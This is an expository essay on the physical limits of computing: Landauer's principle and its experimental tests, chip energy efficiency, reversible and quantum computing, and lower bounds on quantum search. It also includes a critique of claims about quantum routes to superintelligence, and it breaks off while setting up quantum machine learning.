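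To erase the bit, they first dimmed the laser, which lowered the barrier from more than 8kT to about 2.2kT. Collisions with water molecules could then knock the bead across within about ten seconds. Next they moved the cell of water so that its drag pushed the bead towards the left well with increasing force. Finally they stopped pushing and raised the barrier again. The procedure was the same whichever side the bead started on.

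They filmed the bead about 500 times a second and calculated the heat from the force on it and the distance it moved, averaging over a few hundred runs for each setting. Slower erasures gave off less heat, and the excess over the limit was inversely proportional to the duration. By their fit, a ten-second push gave off about 1.5kT. Extrapolating to an infinitely slow push gave 0.72kT, compared with a predicted 0.693kT. The limit applies only to the average, and some single runs gave off less heat than the limit, or even absorbed heat, because chance collisions did part of the work.

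In this experiment, the bead sometimes ended up in the wrong well, and the averages include only the runs that worked. Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer (2014), in *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap*, avoided this problem with a higher barrier of 13kT. A camera tracked a 200-nanometre particle, and electrodes pushed it every hundredth of a second to imitate the forces of two wells. They measured 0.71 ± 0.03kT for a complete erasure. They also ran a control in which they lowered and raised the barrier in the same way but didn't push the particle to one side, so it could end up in either well, and measured 0.05 ± 0.03kT. The difference is good evidence that the heat comes from reducing two possible states to one rather than from moving the barrier. *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019) reviews an electrical experiment that supports the same conclusion,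 showing that transferring charge across a resistor without erasing information can dissipate much less than kT ln 2.

All these figures leave out the energy used by the laser, the camera and the computer. Jun and colleagues excluded it to isolate the heat from the particle itself. *Information-thermodynamics link revisited* (2019) objects that moving a barrier takes at least several kT of work, which the energy accounts should include. The tests show that the memory itself can give off as little as kT ln 2 of heat, but they can't show that a complete machine could run on so little, or that no other kind of device could do better.

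### The dispute over the proof

The philosopher of science John Norton thinks the principle has never had a sound proof. A memory that holds random data is in one definite state, but we don't know which. Norton (2013) argues in *The End of the Thermodynamics of Computation* that this uncertainty isn't thermodynamic entropy, so erasing the data needn't lower the memory's entropy. In the standard procedure, the extra k ln 2 appears when the barrier comes down and the particle spreads over both wells, and Norton sees no proof that every possible eraser must include this step.

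Jordan and Manikandan (2019), in *Some Like It Hot*, reply that a computer has to reset a bit by one procedure that works for both 0 and 1. (This is Andrew Jordan, not the Jordan who designed the low-energy clock.) If it used a different procedure for each, the choice would depend on which value the bit held, so a copy of the information would still exist somewhere else. Norton answers that they are guessing how all devices must work from how present computers work. Ladyman and Robertson (2013), in *Landauer Defended*, instead defend a proof from 2007, according to which a machine that beat the limit could be part of an engine that broke the second law. Most physicists accept the principle. It seems about as secure as the second law for erasers of the kind Landauer described, and somewhat less secure as a statement about every conceivable device.

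Norton's other argument matters more for computing. At the scale of single molecules, random thermal motion carries a process backwards as readily as forwards unless something drives it. If a step creates entropy ΔS, the odds that the system is in the final state rather than the initial one are e^(ΔS/k) to 1. Creating k ln 2 of entropy gives odds of only 2 to 1. Odds of 20 to 1 require 3k, and odds of 7 × 10^10 to 1 require 25k. At 300 kelvin, creating 25k of entropy means releasing about 10^-19 joules of heat, or 36 times Landauer's limit. Norton argues that every molecular-scale step must release roughly this much heat, whether or not it erases anything.

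If Norton is right, the true minimum is higher than Landauer's, and avoiding erasure doesn't help much. Jordan and Manikandan think slow work from outside can drive the process reliably without extra dissipation. The control experiment seems to support them, but it didn't count the energy dissipated in the apparatus, where Norton says much of the dissipation occurs. Each bit also may not need its own 25kT, since one large clock signal can drive many bits together.

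### Present chips against the limit

To compare a chip with Landauer's limit, we need to know how many bits a FLOP erases. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a self-described rough research note, estimates about 10 for an 8-bit FLOP. The operation takes in two 8-bit numbers and puts out one, which erases 8 bits, and intermediate steps add a little more. Landauer's limit allows 3.5 × 10^20 bit erasures per joule, or about 3 × 10^19 FLOP/J. Forethought puts chips of early 2025 at about 10^13 FLOP/J, so their efficiency could improve by 6.5 orders of magnitude before reaching the limit.

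That figure for present chips was generous. In October 2024, the Nvidia H100 achieved up to 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP/J in 16-bit arithmetic and Meta's MTIA chip up to 2.1 × 10^12, according to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024). The H100's rate doubles to about 2.8 × 10^12 FLOP/J in 8-bit arithmetic.

Nvidia's flagship for 2026 is Rubin, a GPU with 336 billion transistors, as SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia debuts Rubin chip with 336B transistors and 50 petaflops* (2026) reports. Nvidia specifies a 100-megawatt site with 40,000 of these GPUs, which together perform 7 × 10^20 8-bit FLOP/s. Dividing by 10^8 watts gives 7 × 10^12 FLOP/J, which is a factor of five million, or 6.7 orders of magnitude, below Forethought's limit. The calculation includes 2,500 watts for each GPU and its share of everything else on the site. If the GPU itself drew half of that, counting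 only its power would reduce the factor to 2.5 million. The FLOP/s figure is also a peak rate, which real programs don't reach.

The count of 10 erasures is more doubtful than the chip figures. Takahashi (2023), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, estimates that an operation on N-bit numbers loses about N bits if the circuit uses ideal reversible gates, and more realistically N log N bits, or 24 for 8-bit numbers. Ordinary circuits lose more because they erase information at every gate, not just at the end. A standard 8-bit multiplier contains 64 AND gates and 56 small adding circuits. If each of these 120 parts loses about one bit, the limit is about 3 × 10^18 FLOP/J, a tenth of Forethought's. A circuit could reach Forethought's figure only if most of its gates were reversible, although Forethought presents it as a limit for irreversible computing.

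### Why ordinary transistors stop sooner

Nearly all chips today use CMOS (complementary metal-oxide semiconductor) transistors, which represent 0 and 1 by low and high voltages. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates how efficient such chips can become. It divides the energy of a floating-point operation (FLOP) into the energy used to switch the transistors and the energy used to charge the wires between them.

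Noise determines how much energy a switch needs. If the barrier between 0 and 1 were only about kT ln 2 high, thermal motion would flip the bit constantly, and making it reliable takes one or two orders of magnitude more energy. Ho and colleagues allow between 3 × 10^-20 and 10^-18 joules per switch. The logarithmic midpoint of that range is about 60 times Landauer's limit and close to the 10^-19 joules that Norton's formula gives for a very reliable step, so the philosophical dispute makes little practical difference for CMOS.

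Charging a wire of capacitance C to a voltage V and draining it again uses about CV² of energy. On-chip wires have a capacitance of about 2 × 10^-10 farads per metre, which hardly changed between 2007 and 2022. Ho and colleagues estimate that the H100 has roughly 240 nanometres of wire per transistor. At 0.7 volts, charging and draining that length uses 2.4 × 10^-17 joules, or 8,000 times Landauer's limit. Smaller transistors would shorten the wires, and lower voltages would help even more because the energy is proportional to V². But the voltage must be high enough to keep a transistor's "on" and "off" states distinct. In theory a circuit can work at 36 millivolts, where the current through an "on" transistor is only about four times the current through an "off" one. Ho and colleagues expect that correcting the resulting errors would use up the energy saved, and take 0.1 volts as the lowest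 practical value. Leakage, the current that flows through transistors that are off, is small in most of their cases.

Both energies must then be multiplied by the number of transistors that switch in one FLOP. A bare 4-bit multiplier has about 300 transistors, of which perhaps 30 switch at a time, but real chips need far more for control and flexibility. The H100 has about 148,000 transistors for each 16-bit operation it performs per clock cycle, while a bare 16-bit multiplier needs about 4,800. Even if only a third of the chip works on 16-bit arithmetic, that part has about ten times as many transistors per operation as the bare multiplier. Ho and colleagues therefore assume a range of 30 to 3,000 switches per 4-bit FLOP.

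They repeatedly drew random values from all these ranges and got a typical maximum of 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit FLOP/J, uncertain by a factor of about five in either direction. The energy of a multiplication grows roughly as the square of the number of bits, so the corresponding maximum in 16-bit arithmetic is 2.9 × 10^14 FLOP/J, or 207 times the H100's efficiency.

The same rule gives 1.2 × 10^15 for 8-bit arithmetic, about 170 times Rubin's figure. The remaining factor is about 180 for 16-bit arithmetic and about 340 for 4-bit. Progress since the H100 looks small partly because the Rubin figures cover a whole site, while the H100 figure covers only the chip. Nvidia also seems to have put most of its effort into the shorter formats, since Rubin is more than four times as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit.

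| Limit for 8-bit arithmetic | FLOP/J | Factor above Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| Rubin, whole site | 7 × 10^12 | 1 |
| CMOS, by the estimate of Ho and colleagues | 1.2 × 10^15 | 170 |
| Landauer's limit, 120 erasures per FLOP | 3 × 10^18 | 400,000 |
| Landauer's limit, 10 erasures per FLOP | 3.5 × 10^19 | 5 million |

The factor of 170 is a limit that applies to only one technology. Ho and colleagues leave out analogue chips, optical connections, designs that compute inside the memory, and reversible logic. Any of these might do better, though the estimate doesn't show that they will.

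### Computing without erasing

Landauer considered a computer that never deleted anything, but he gave up on the idea because the records of every step would soon fill the memory (Quanta Magazine, 2025). His younger colleague Charles Bennett found a way round this in 1973. The computer runs the calculation forwards, keeping all the records, and copies the answer into a blank part of its memory. Then it runs the calculation backwards, which returns every record to blank.

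The Toffoli gate, which flips a third bit if the first two are both 1, shows why this works. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends up as the AND of the other two, which are unchanged. Applying the gate again turns the third bit back to 0. Landauer's limit doesn't apply to this reset, because the machine still holds the inputs that determine the third bit, so no two of its states merge into one. Only the input and the answer are left at the end, and even if the computer has to erase those, they may be tiny compared with the records.

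Bennett's method doubles the number of steps and needs enormous amounts of memory. A training run of 10^21 FLOP that recorded 10 bits per FLOP would produce 10^22 bits, or about a billion terabytes. Bennett later found a compromise that uses less memory but more steps. In an example with 1,024 segments, the computer runs the first segment, runs the second, and then undoes the first to free its memory, so it takes three runs to advance two segments. Treating each pair as a single longer segment and repeating the procedure ten times covers all 1,024 segments with 3^10 = 59,049 runs, about 58 times as many as an ordinary computer needs. The computer never has to store more than 11 intermediate results besides the input.

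A reversible program saves no energy on an ordinary chip, which drains the charge from its wires after every switch whatever the program does. On an H100, Bennett's original method would roughly double the electricity bill. To save energy, the hardware has to recover the charge, which requires raising and lowering voltages gradually. The energy wasted is then inversely proportional to the time taken, as with the bead. A circuit that runs ten times slower wastes a tenth as much energy per operation, but it takes ten times as many circuits to do the same work in the same time. Using 2023 prices, Ho and colleagues put the price of an H100 at $30,000 and its electricity over five years at about $3,000, so saving all the electricity wouldn't pay for even one extra chip. Reversible hardware will make economic sense for most users only if chips become much cheaper relative to power, or if users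 can't get more power at a reasonable price.

The British start-up Vaire Computing has built a chip of this kind. In May 2025 the company said early tests suggested that it could halve the electricity many computations need, though Kahn (2025) noted in *Fortune* that nobody had independently verified this. In the test chip, Ice River, energy swings back and forth somewhat like a pendulum between the circuit and a power supply on the same chip, so part of it can be reused in the next operation. Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* explains that researchers had known since the 1960s that such a system was possible and had demonstrated reversible logic in the 1990s. Vaire's technology chief, Hannah Earley, told eeNews Europe that the team had concentrated on the power supply, so the chip's logic consists of simple shift registers (which pass bits along a line) and adders,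 made in an old 22-nanometre process.

TechRadar's *More like a pendulum than a hammer* gives the saving as about 30%. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* reports "energy-recovery factors" of 1.41 for an adder and 1.77 for a plain array of capacitors, at 500 megahertz. If the factor is a conventional circuit's energy use divided by Ice River's, 1.41 means a saving of 29%, which is consistent with TechRadar's figure. Recovering energy at that speed with the power supply on the chip is an achievement. But 1.41 is far smaller than the factor of several thousand between the CMOS limit and Landauer's, and an adder is far simpler than an AI accelerator.

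### Quantum computers and the cost of cold

Every quantum gate is reversible, and Takahashi points out that Landauer's limit doesn't apply to quantum computation as long as the quantum state survives. In practice, qubits constantly pick up errors. To find them, the machine has to keep measuring extra qubits and resetting those qubits for the next round. Each reset discards entropy and so gives off heat.

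Many quantum computers also have to be extremely cold. To move heat Q from a cold chip at temperature T_c to a room at temperature T_h, even an ideal refrigerator needs work

W = Q(T_h − T_c)/T_c.

An ideal refrigerator in a room at 300 kelvin needs about 30,000 joules of work to remove one joule of heat from a chip at 10 millikelvin. At 1 kelvin, cold enough for some qubits made from single electrons in silicon, it needs only 299. Cooling does not avoid Landauer's limit. The minimum heat released by erasing a bit is 30,000 times lower at 10 millikelvin than at room temperature, but the refrigerator's work also becomes heat, which brings the total released into the room back to kT_h ln 2, where T_h is the room's temperature.

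Even so, the unavoidable heat is negligible. If a machine with a million qubits resets half of them every microsecond, it performs 5 × 10^11 resets a second. Each reset releases at least 2.87 × 10^-21 joules, counted at room temperature, so the minimum total is 1.4 billionths of a watt.

Real refrigerators use far more energy. *Estimating The Energy Consumption of Quantum Computing from A Full System Aspect* (2026) puts the power draw of a refrigerator working near 10 millikelvin at tens of kilowatts, even when the computer is idle. A large one might draw 30 kilowatts to remove 30 microwatts of heat at 20 millikelvin, which is a billion joules of work per joule of heat, about 70,000 times the ideal figure. The same 30 kilowatts could run twelve Rubin GPUs, which together perform about 2 × 10^17 8-bit FLOP/s.

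Larger quantum computers will need more power, but how much more is uncertain. *Towards identifying possible fault-tolerant advantage of quantum linear system algorithms* (2025) estimates energy use by multiplying the number of physical qubits by the power per qubit and the running time, and notes that estimates of the hardware parameters vary widely. *Energetics of Fault-Tolerant Spin-Qubit Quantum Computation* (2026) models a machine whose qubits are electron spins in a semiconductor. The refrigerator uses most of the energy until error correction is added, which requires so many more qubits that the control electronics become the largest energy user. Adding more of the present equipment would then exceed the refrigerator's capacity. Electronics designed to work in the cold could cut the energy a hundredfold, and a million-qubit machine might then run on well under a megawatt, or less than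 one watt per qubit. These figures are estimates from a design study, since no machine of that size exists.

A low power draw saves energy only if the calculation is also short enough. *Unveiling Energetic Advantage in Superconducting Cat-Qubits Quantum Computation* (2026) models superconducting qubits that suppress one type of error by design, and compares them with the best classical computers on the quantum Fourier transform, a building block of the quantum method for factoring. It finds that the quantum machine starts to save energy at a smaller problem size than it needs to save time, even when the energy for realistic refrigeration and control electronics is included. But the transform's result is in amplitudes that nobody can read out directly, so this isn't yet an energy saving on a complete task.

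*Estimating The Energy Consumption of Quantum Computing from A Full System Aspect* is more cautious. It cites earlier work suggesting that a quantum computer has to be more than about 100 times faster than a classical one to make up for the energy its cooling uses. Delays also add to the energy used. If the classical computer that interprets the error measurements can't keep up, the quantum computer has to wait while its refrigerator keeps drawing tens of kilowatts. An algorithm that needs far fewer steps than a classical one can therefore still use more energy.

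## The limit on quantum search: why most problems get no exponential speed-up

The number of steps a quantum computer saves depends on the problem. Mathematicians almost completely understand the problem of searching a list that has no useful order, such as a million keys of which one opens a lock. The searcher can try a key and see whether it works, but can't look inside the lock for clues. Computer scientists call such a test a black box, or oracle, and each use of it a query. An ordinary computer that tries one key after another needs about 500,000 queries on average. In 1996 the computer scientist Lov Grover published a quantum algorithm that needs about 785.

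### Grover's algorithm as a rotation

The algorithm starts with an equal superposition of all N items. For a million items, each amplitude is 1/√N = 0.001, so a measurement now would have a one-in-a-million chance of finding the marked item. The machine then repeats two steps. First, the query flips the sign of the marked item's amplitude, from 0.001 to −0.001. Second, the machine reflects every amplitude about their average, m, so an amplitude a becomes 2m − a. Since m is still almost exactly 0.001, the marked amplitude becomes 0.003, and the others barely change. The next round raises it to 0.005.

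With four items, one round is enough. The amplitudes all start at 1/2. The query changes the marked item's amplitude to −1/2, which lowers the average to 1/4. Reflecting about 1/4 turns −1/2 into 1 and each 1/2 into 0, so a measurement is certain to find the marked item.

The unmarked items always share the same amplitude, so one can draw the state as an arrow in a plane, with the marked item along one axis and all the others along the second. The arrow starts at a small angle θ from the axis of unmarked items, where sin θ = 1/√N. Each round consists of two reflections, which together turn the arrow by 2θ towards the marked item. After j rounds the angle is (2j + 1)θ. The probability of success, as Boyer, Brassard and colleagues (1996), in *Tight bounds on quantum searching*, worked out, is therefore

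sin²((2j + 1)θ).

For a million items, θ is 0.001 radians, and the arrow has to turn to a right angle, or 1.571 radians, which takes 785 rounds.

| Queries | Chance of success, Grover | Chance of success, ordinary search |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0009% | 0.0001% |
| 100 | 4% | 0.01% |
| 392 | 50% | 0.04% |
| 785 | over 99.9999% | 0.08% |
| 1,570 | under 0.0001% | 0.16% |

The last row looks odd because the arrow keeps turning after it passes the marked item. The machine has to stop at the right moment, which depends on how many items are marked. With t marked items, that moment comes after about (π/4)√(N/t) rounds. If four of the million keys opened the lock, a search of 785 rounds would almost certainly fail. When t is unknown, Boyer and colleagues stop the search at random moments, check the result, and gradually widen the range of moments. On average, this takes less than four times as many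 rounds as a search with t known in advance.

Each round also takes more than one run of the test. Leftover records of the test's steps would stop the amplitudes from interfering, so the machine has to clear those records by running the test backwards, as in Bennett's method for computing without erasure. Boyer and colleagues count two runs per round for this reason.

### Why no quantum algorithm can do better

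Bennett, Bernstein and colleagues (1996) proved in *Strengths and Weaknesses of Quantum Computing* that any quantum algorithm for this kind of search needs at least on the order of √N queries. According to Aaronson (2022), in *How Much Structure Is Needed for Huge Quantum Speedups?*, they had the result in 1994, before Grover discovered his algorithm.

The proof compares two runs of the same algorithm, one on a list with nothing marked and one on a list with item y marked. If the algorithm can find y, the two runs must end in clearly different states. Only queries about y can increase the difference between the states, since every other query gets the same answer in both runs. The steps between queries can't increase it, because quantum gates preserve the distance between two states.

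Let a_i be the amplitude with which the i-th query asks about y in the run with nothing marked. Flipping the sign of that part moves the two states apart by at most 2a_i. After T queries, the distance D between them is at most 2(a₁ + a₂ + ... + a_T). The square of a sum of T numbers is at most T times the sum of their squares, so

D² ≤ 4T(a₁² + a₂² + ... + a_T²).

We can add this up over every possible y. For a single query, the squared amplitudes over all N items are probabilities, so they add up to 1. Over T queries they add up to T, so the sum of D² over all y is at most 4T², and the average is at most 4T²/N. The algorithm can't be designed to favour the marked item, because nobody knows in advance which one it is, so D² stays tiny for most items until T is comparable to √N.

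In *Grover's quantum searching algorithm is optimal*, Zalka (2008) gives the proof in this form and shows that near-certain success requires T to be at least √(N/2), or 707 for a million items. He then refines the argument to close the gap between 707 and 785, showing that for any number of queries up to about (π/4)√N, no quantum algorithm has a better chance of success than Grover's.

The square root appears because amplitudes add up before they are squared to give probabilities. A hundred queries that each move the state by 0.002 can move it by 0.2 in total, and 0.2² is 4%, the figure in the table. In an ordinary search, the probabilities add up directly, so a hundred queries give a hundred chances in a million.

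The proof of this limit counts only queries and allows any amount of other computing, so more qubits or faster gates between queries wouldn't reduce the number of queries. A faster search has to use information about the inside of the black box or answer a different question. *Asymptotic bounds on quantum partial search algorithm and its applications* (2026) deals with one such question, where a user only wants to know which block of the list contains the marked item. A modified algorithm does better than Grover's on this question.

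### Quantum machines in parallel

If a hundred ordinary computers each search a hundredth of the list, they finish a hundred times sooner than one would. If a hundred quantum computers divide the list the same way, each searches 10,000 items in about 79 queries, compared with 785 for one machine searching the whole list. The search is only ten times faster, and the machines make ten times as many queries in total. Zalka proved that p quantum computers can cut the search time by a factor of √p at most, even if they share entangled states.

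Running machines in parallel therefore reduces the quantum advantage. One quantum computer needs about 640 times fewer queries than one ordinary computer to search a million items. With a hundred machines on each side, the ratio is 64, and with ten thousand on each side it is about 6. This comparison favors the quantum machines, since it assumes that a quantum query takes no longer than an ordinary one and that as many quantum machines are available as ordinary ones. Large computing tasks usually run on thousands of chips at once, where Grover's algorithm offers the least advantage.

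### Shor's algorithm and the hidden period

Factoring has a pattern that an unordered list lacks. For example, dividing successive powers of 2 by 21 leaves remainders of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 11, and then 1 again, so the remainders repeat with period 6. Because 2⁶ leaves a remainder of 1, 2⁶ − 1 is a multiple of 21. It also equals (2³ − 1)(2³ + 1), or 7 × 9. The first bracket shares the factor 7 with 21 and the second shares the factor 3, which gives 21 = 7 × 3. The method sometimes fails for a particular starting number (here 2), but then another one will work.

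Finding the period is the hard part. The period for a 2,048-bit number can be hundreds of digits long, so no ordinary computer could list the remainders until they repeat. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor discovered a quantum method that finds the period in a number of steps polynomial in the length of the original number.

For 21, the machine could start with an equal superposition of the exponents from 0 to 511 and compute the remainder for each. Suppose it measures the remainder and gets 4. The exponents left in the superposition are 2, 8, 14, 20 and so on, six apart. Measuring the exponent now would give only one of these at random, which wouldn't reveal the spacing, so the machine first applies the quantum Fourier transform. This makes the amplitudes cancel except near multiples of 512/6, at 0, 85, 171 and so on. A reading of 85 is close to a sixth of 512, which shows that the period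 is six. Some readings, such as 0, give no information, and the machine has to run again.

This works only because the remainders repeat across the whole range of exponents. Every exponent contributes to the same pattern, so the cancellation can remove nearly all the wrong readings at once. In an unordered list, nothing about the 999,999 wrong keys points to the right one. Running the method on numbers large enough to matter in cryptography also requires a large error-corrected machine, but that is an engineering problem, not a limit on the algorithm.

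### How much structure is enough

Many problems fall between these two. In the collision problem, a function takes each of its values exactly twice, and the task is to find two inputs with the same output. Aaronson describes how a quantum computer comes close with one query. It computes the function on a superposition of all inputs and measures the output, which leaves a superposition of two inputs with the same output. But measuring the inputs reveals only one of them, and the other is lost. For a million inputs, an ordinary computer needs about 1,000 queries, while the best quantum algorithm needs about 100, the cube root of the number of inputs. Aaronson and Yaoyun Shi proved in 2002 that no quantum algorithm can improve on the cube root by more than a constant factor.

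A general theorem also covers yes-or-no questions for which any list of bits is a valid input. If a quantum computer answers such a question with Q queries, an ordinary computer needs at most about Q⁴. An exponential saving in queries on a yes-or-no question therefore requires a promise about the input, for instance that it encodes a periodic function. For some questions without a promise, such as whether the number of 1s is even, a quantum computer saves at most a constant factor.

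Aaronson and Ambainis conjectured in *The Need for Structure in Quantum Speedups* (2009) that an ordinary algorithm can imitate any quantum algorithm on most inputs with only polynomially more queries. If they are right, an exponential advantage requires a promise that limits the inputs to a small, highly unusual set. They could derive their conjecture only by assuming another one, about polynomials, which is still open.

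Blanc, Docter and colleagues (2026) proved part of the conjecture in *Quantum Speedups Require Structure or Depth*. They group queries into rounds of simultaneous queries and show that, if the number of rounds is fixed, an ordinary computer can imitate the quantum one as conjectured. Before 2026 this was unproven even for a single round. Two other groups proved related results at about the same time. An exponential advantage on unstructured yes-or-no problems would therefore need a number of rounds that grows polynomially with the number of queries. Shor's period-finding, by contrast, needs only one round. This matters in practice because long sequences of dependent steps are especially hard for error-prone quantum hardware. The general conjecture remains unproven, and the best bound that covers any number of rounds is exponential.

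In 2022, Takashi Yamakawa and Mark Zhandry found a search problem that a quantum computer can solve exponentially faster than an ordinary one, although it uses a random function with no pattern. The function sends each string of bits to 0 or 1, and the task is to find a list of strings that all go to 0 and together form a valid word in a given error-correcting code. The code gives the problem structure, so the word "unstructured" needs care. The result doesn't refute the conjecture, which covers only yes-or-no questions, and Aaronson calls the task not especially useful.

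Outside black-box problems, he thinks exponential speed-ups seem real for factoring and related problems about groups, for simulating quantum physics and chemistry, and for a few specialised tasks. He considers simulation the most likely of these to be economically useful. Most of the other known speed-ups are quadratic or smaller, and he thinks it will be a long time, if ever, before they give any advantage after error correction.

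### P, NP and BQP

Black-box theorems concern the number of queries, but a real computer also has to carry out the test and can examine the problem's details. Computer scientists sort real problems into classes by how the number of steps grows with the input size n.

P contains the yes-or-no problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a polynomial number of steps, such as n² or n³. NP contains those for which a "yes" answer has a proof that an ordinary computer can check in polynomial time. For example, it may be very hard to decide whether any setting of n switches satisfies a long list of conditions, but it is easy to check a proposed setting. This problem, called satisfiability, is NP-complete, which means that it is in NP and that a polynomial-time method for solving it would give one for every problem in NP. Thousands of problems in scheduling, routing and design are also NP-complete.

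BQP contains the yes-or-no problems that a quantum computer can solve in polynomial time with at most a one-third chance of error. Repeating the calculation and taking a majority vote makes the error as small as anyone likes, so the exact value of one third isn't important. Factoring, phrased as a yes-or-no question about the size of a factor, is in both NP and BQP. Nobody has shown that it is in P, and most experts think it isn't NP-complete.

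Everything in P is in BQP, but little else has been proved about how P, NP and BQP relate. Most computer scientists believe, without proof, that P is smaller than NP, that BQP is larger than P, and that no NP-complete problem is in BQP. *Limits on Efficient Computation in the Physical World* explains that proving the last of these seems far out of reach, even assuming that P and NP differ. According to *NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality*, no one knows whether a fast quantum algorithm for NP-complete problems would imply that P equals NP.

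Bennett and colleagues proved that no fast quantum method can solve an NP-complete problem by treating it as a black box, but they warned that this doesn't rule out fast quantum methods in general. With n switches there are 2^n settings, and Grover's algorithm searches them in about 2^(n/2) queries. For 100 switches, that cuts the number of queries from about 10^30 to about 10^15. The algorithm roughly doubles the size of problem that a given number of queries can solve, but the queries needed still grow exponentially with n.

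The square-root limit doesn't apply to algorithms that use the details of a problem. In 1999 the computer scientist Uwe Schöning found an ordinary randomised method for the version of satisfiability in which each condition involves three switches. It takes about (4/3)^n tries for n switches, or 3 × 10^12 for 100 switches, which is hundreds of times fewer than Grover's algorithm needs when it ignores the conditions. Combining the two methods does better still. *Theory of quantum computation* bases its case for the conjecture on the widespread belief that NP-complete problems are hard because solving them amounts to searching a space without structure. Decades of failed attempts make this plausible but don't prove it.

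### What no computer can compute

The halting problem, deciding whether an arbitrary program will eventually stop, has no general solution method. Alan Turing proved this in 1936 for an idealised computer with unlimited memory, the Turing machine. Suppose a program H could decide this for any program and input. One could then write a program D that takes a program as input, uses H to check whether that program would stop when given its own text, and does the opposite, running for ever if H's answer is yes and stopping if it is no. If D receives its own text, H's answer about it is wrong either way, so H can't exist.

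A quantum computer can't be H either, because an ordinary computer can imitate it, as *Quantum Computation* describes. If each gate can send a state to two others, as the Hadamard gate does, a calculation with G gates has 2^G routes. An ordinary computer can follow the routes one at a time, multiply the amplitudes along each, and add up the products for all routes that end in the same result. These totals give the same probabilities as the quantum machine, to any accuracy. Following every route takes a long time, since 50 gates give about 10^15 of them, but it needs little memory because the computer only has to store the current route and the running total.

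Hypercomputation means computing something that no Turing machine can. Proposals for it require a machine to perform infinitely many steps in a finite time, measure quantities with infinite precision, or send signals into its own past. An ordinary superposition provides none of these. A qubit's amplitude may be a number with infinitely many digits, but measuring the qubit gives only a 0 or a 1.

### The argument that quantum computers can't bring superintelligence

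In *On quantum computing for artificial superintelligence* (*European Journal for Philosophy of Science*, 2024), Grabowska and Gunia use these limits to challenge the expectation that quantum computers will set off an intelligence explosion. They consider three ways this might happen.

The most popular scenario, as they see it, is that "quantum supremacy" lets machines cross the barriers of computability and complexity, and superintelligence follows. They answer that physical limits such as Bremermann's apply to every machine, and that quantum computers can't solve uncomputable problems and probably can't solve NP-complete ones efficiently. A second possibility is that quantum versions of existing AI methods will be good enough. For reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, they find evidence only of quadratic speed-ups in how the system chooses its actions, and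 it still has to wait for its environment to respond. For reasoning with networks of probabilities, they object that exact inference is at least as hard as any problem in NP. The remaining possibility is that minds depend on quantum effects, so that a quantum computer could host one. They find no good evidence that brains work this way.

In discussing the first scenario, Grabowska and Gunia confuse "quantum supremacy" with solving uncomputable problems. They treat it as crossing Turing's barrier and so conclude that it doesn't appear feasible. The physicist John Preskill introduced the term to mean that a quantum computer does something no ordinary computer can do in a reasonable time. Google had claimed to achieve this in 2019, with a 53-qubit chip that sampled the outputs of random circuits. People have disputed how far ahead of ordinary computers such experiments were, but nobody claimed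 that the task was uncomputable. Google checked the samples by calculating their probabilities on a large ordinary computer.

Grabowska and Gunia also present some conjectures as facts. At one point they correctly call it a conjecture that quantum computers can't solve NP-complete problems in polynomial time, but later they treat it as certain, citing Aaronson, Ingram and Kretschmer's *The Acrobatics of BQP* (2021). The results in that paper concern black boxes and don't settle what real quantum computers can do. One result describes a black box that makes P equal NP while quantum computers can still do more, which shows how loosely the classes can be related in that setting. Grabowska and Gunia also write that BQP and NP don't overlap, which is wrong, since both contain all of P, and factoring as well.

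The argument's most serious problem would remain even if every conjecture were true. As Yampolskiy answered Walsh, an AI doesn't have to solve unsolvable problems to count as superintelligent. The definition that Grabowska and Gunia take from Bostrom requires only an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. It doesn't require exact solutions to hard problems either. In chess, for example, perfect play on an n × n board provably takes exponentially many steps, yet a program beat the world champion on the ordinary board in 1997 without playing perfectly. Grabowska and Gunia mention research suggesting that human minds look for satisfactory solutions instead of optimal ones. They use it against models of human reasoning, but it counts equally against their own claim that the hardness of exact inference is an obstacle to general intelligence.

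The opposing case is strongest for approximate solutions. Spiropulu and Neven argue that for many optimisation problems a quantum computer can reach the same quality of approximation in quadratically fewer steps, and sometimes in exponentially fewer. They say an AI system with access to better solutions would be more valuable than one without. This argument doesn't require hypercomputation or exact answers to NP-complete problems, so most of what Grabowska and Gunia say about the first scenario doesn't apply to it. It does require speed-ups large enough to outweigh the cost of quantum hardware, on problems that matter to AI. Some optimisation problems have exponential speed-ups, but they may not be the ones that matter to AI.

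The summary of the same essay by Spiropulu and Neven goes much further and suggests that, if quantum processes give rise to consciousness, only quantum AI could expand it. Grabowska and Gunia are more convincing on this point. A warm, wet brain seems likely to destroy delicate quantum states too quickly for them to matter, and people have no talent for problems that quantum computers excel at, such as factoring. Even if brains did use quantum effects, an ordinary computer could in principle imitate them, unless the brain also relied on physics beyond present quantum theory.

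Grabowska and Gunia claim in their abstract that current evidence doesn't support the idea of a quantum route to superintelligence. This modest claim holds up, because a quantum computer can't compute the uncomputable and no known quantum method speeds up every problem exponentially. Anyone who forecasts a quantum intelligence explosion therefore has to name the algorithm that would cause it. Their stronger conclusion, that quantum computers can't contribute to superintelligence at all, doesn't follow. Faster ordinary chips have helped AI advance without removing any barrier, and quantum computers could do the same.

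## Machine learning on quantum computers: data loading, training and readout

Most of the arithmetic in modern AI consists of multiplying matrices by lists of numbers. A quantum gate also multiplies a list of numbers, called amplitudes, by a matrix, and with 40 qubits the list has about a trillion entries. Quantum computers might therefore be able to do the arithmetic for AI, but they would also have to load the data into the amplitudes and read out the answer.

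Sorting film reviews into favourable and unfavourable ones is a simple task that shows the difficulties. Suppose each review becomes a list x of a million numbers, which record how often each of a million words and phrases occurs in it. Its label y is +1 or −1. The classifier gives every word or phrase a weight and labels a new review by the sign of w·x, the sum of each number times its weight. Training chooses the weights that minimise

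Σ(w·xᵢ − yᵢ)² + λ|w|²,

where the last term keeps the weights small. At the minimum, the slope with respect to every weight is zero, which gives

(XᵀX + λI)w = Xᵀy.

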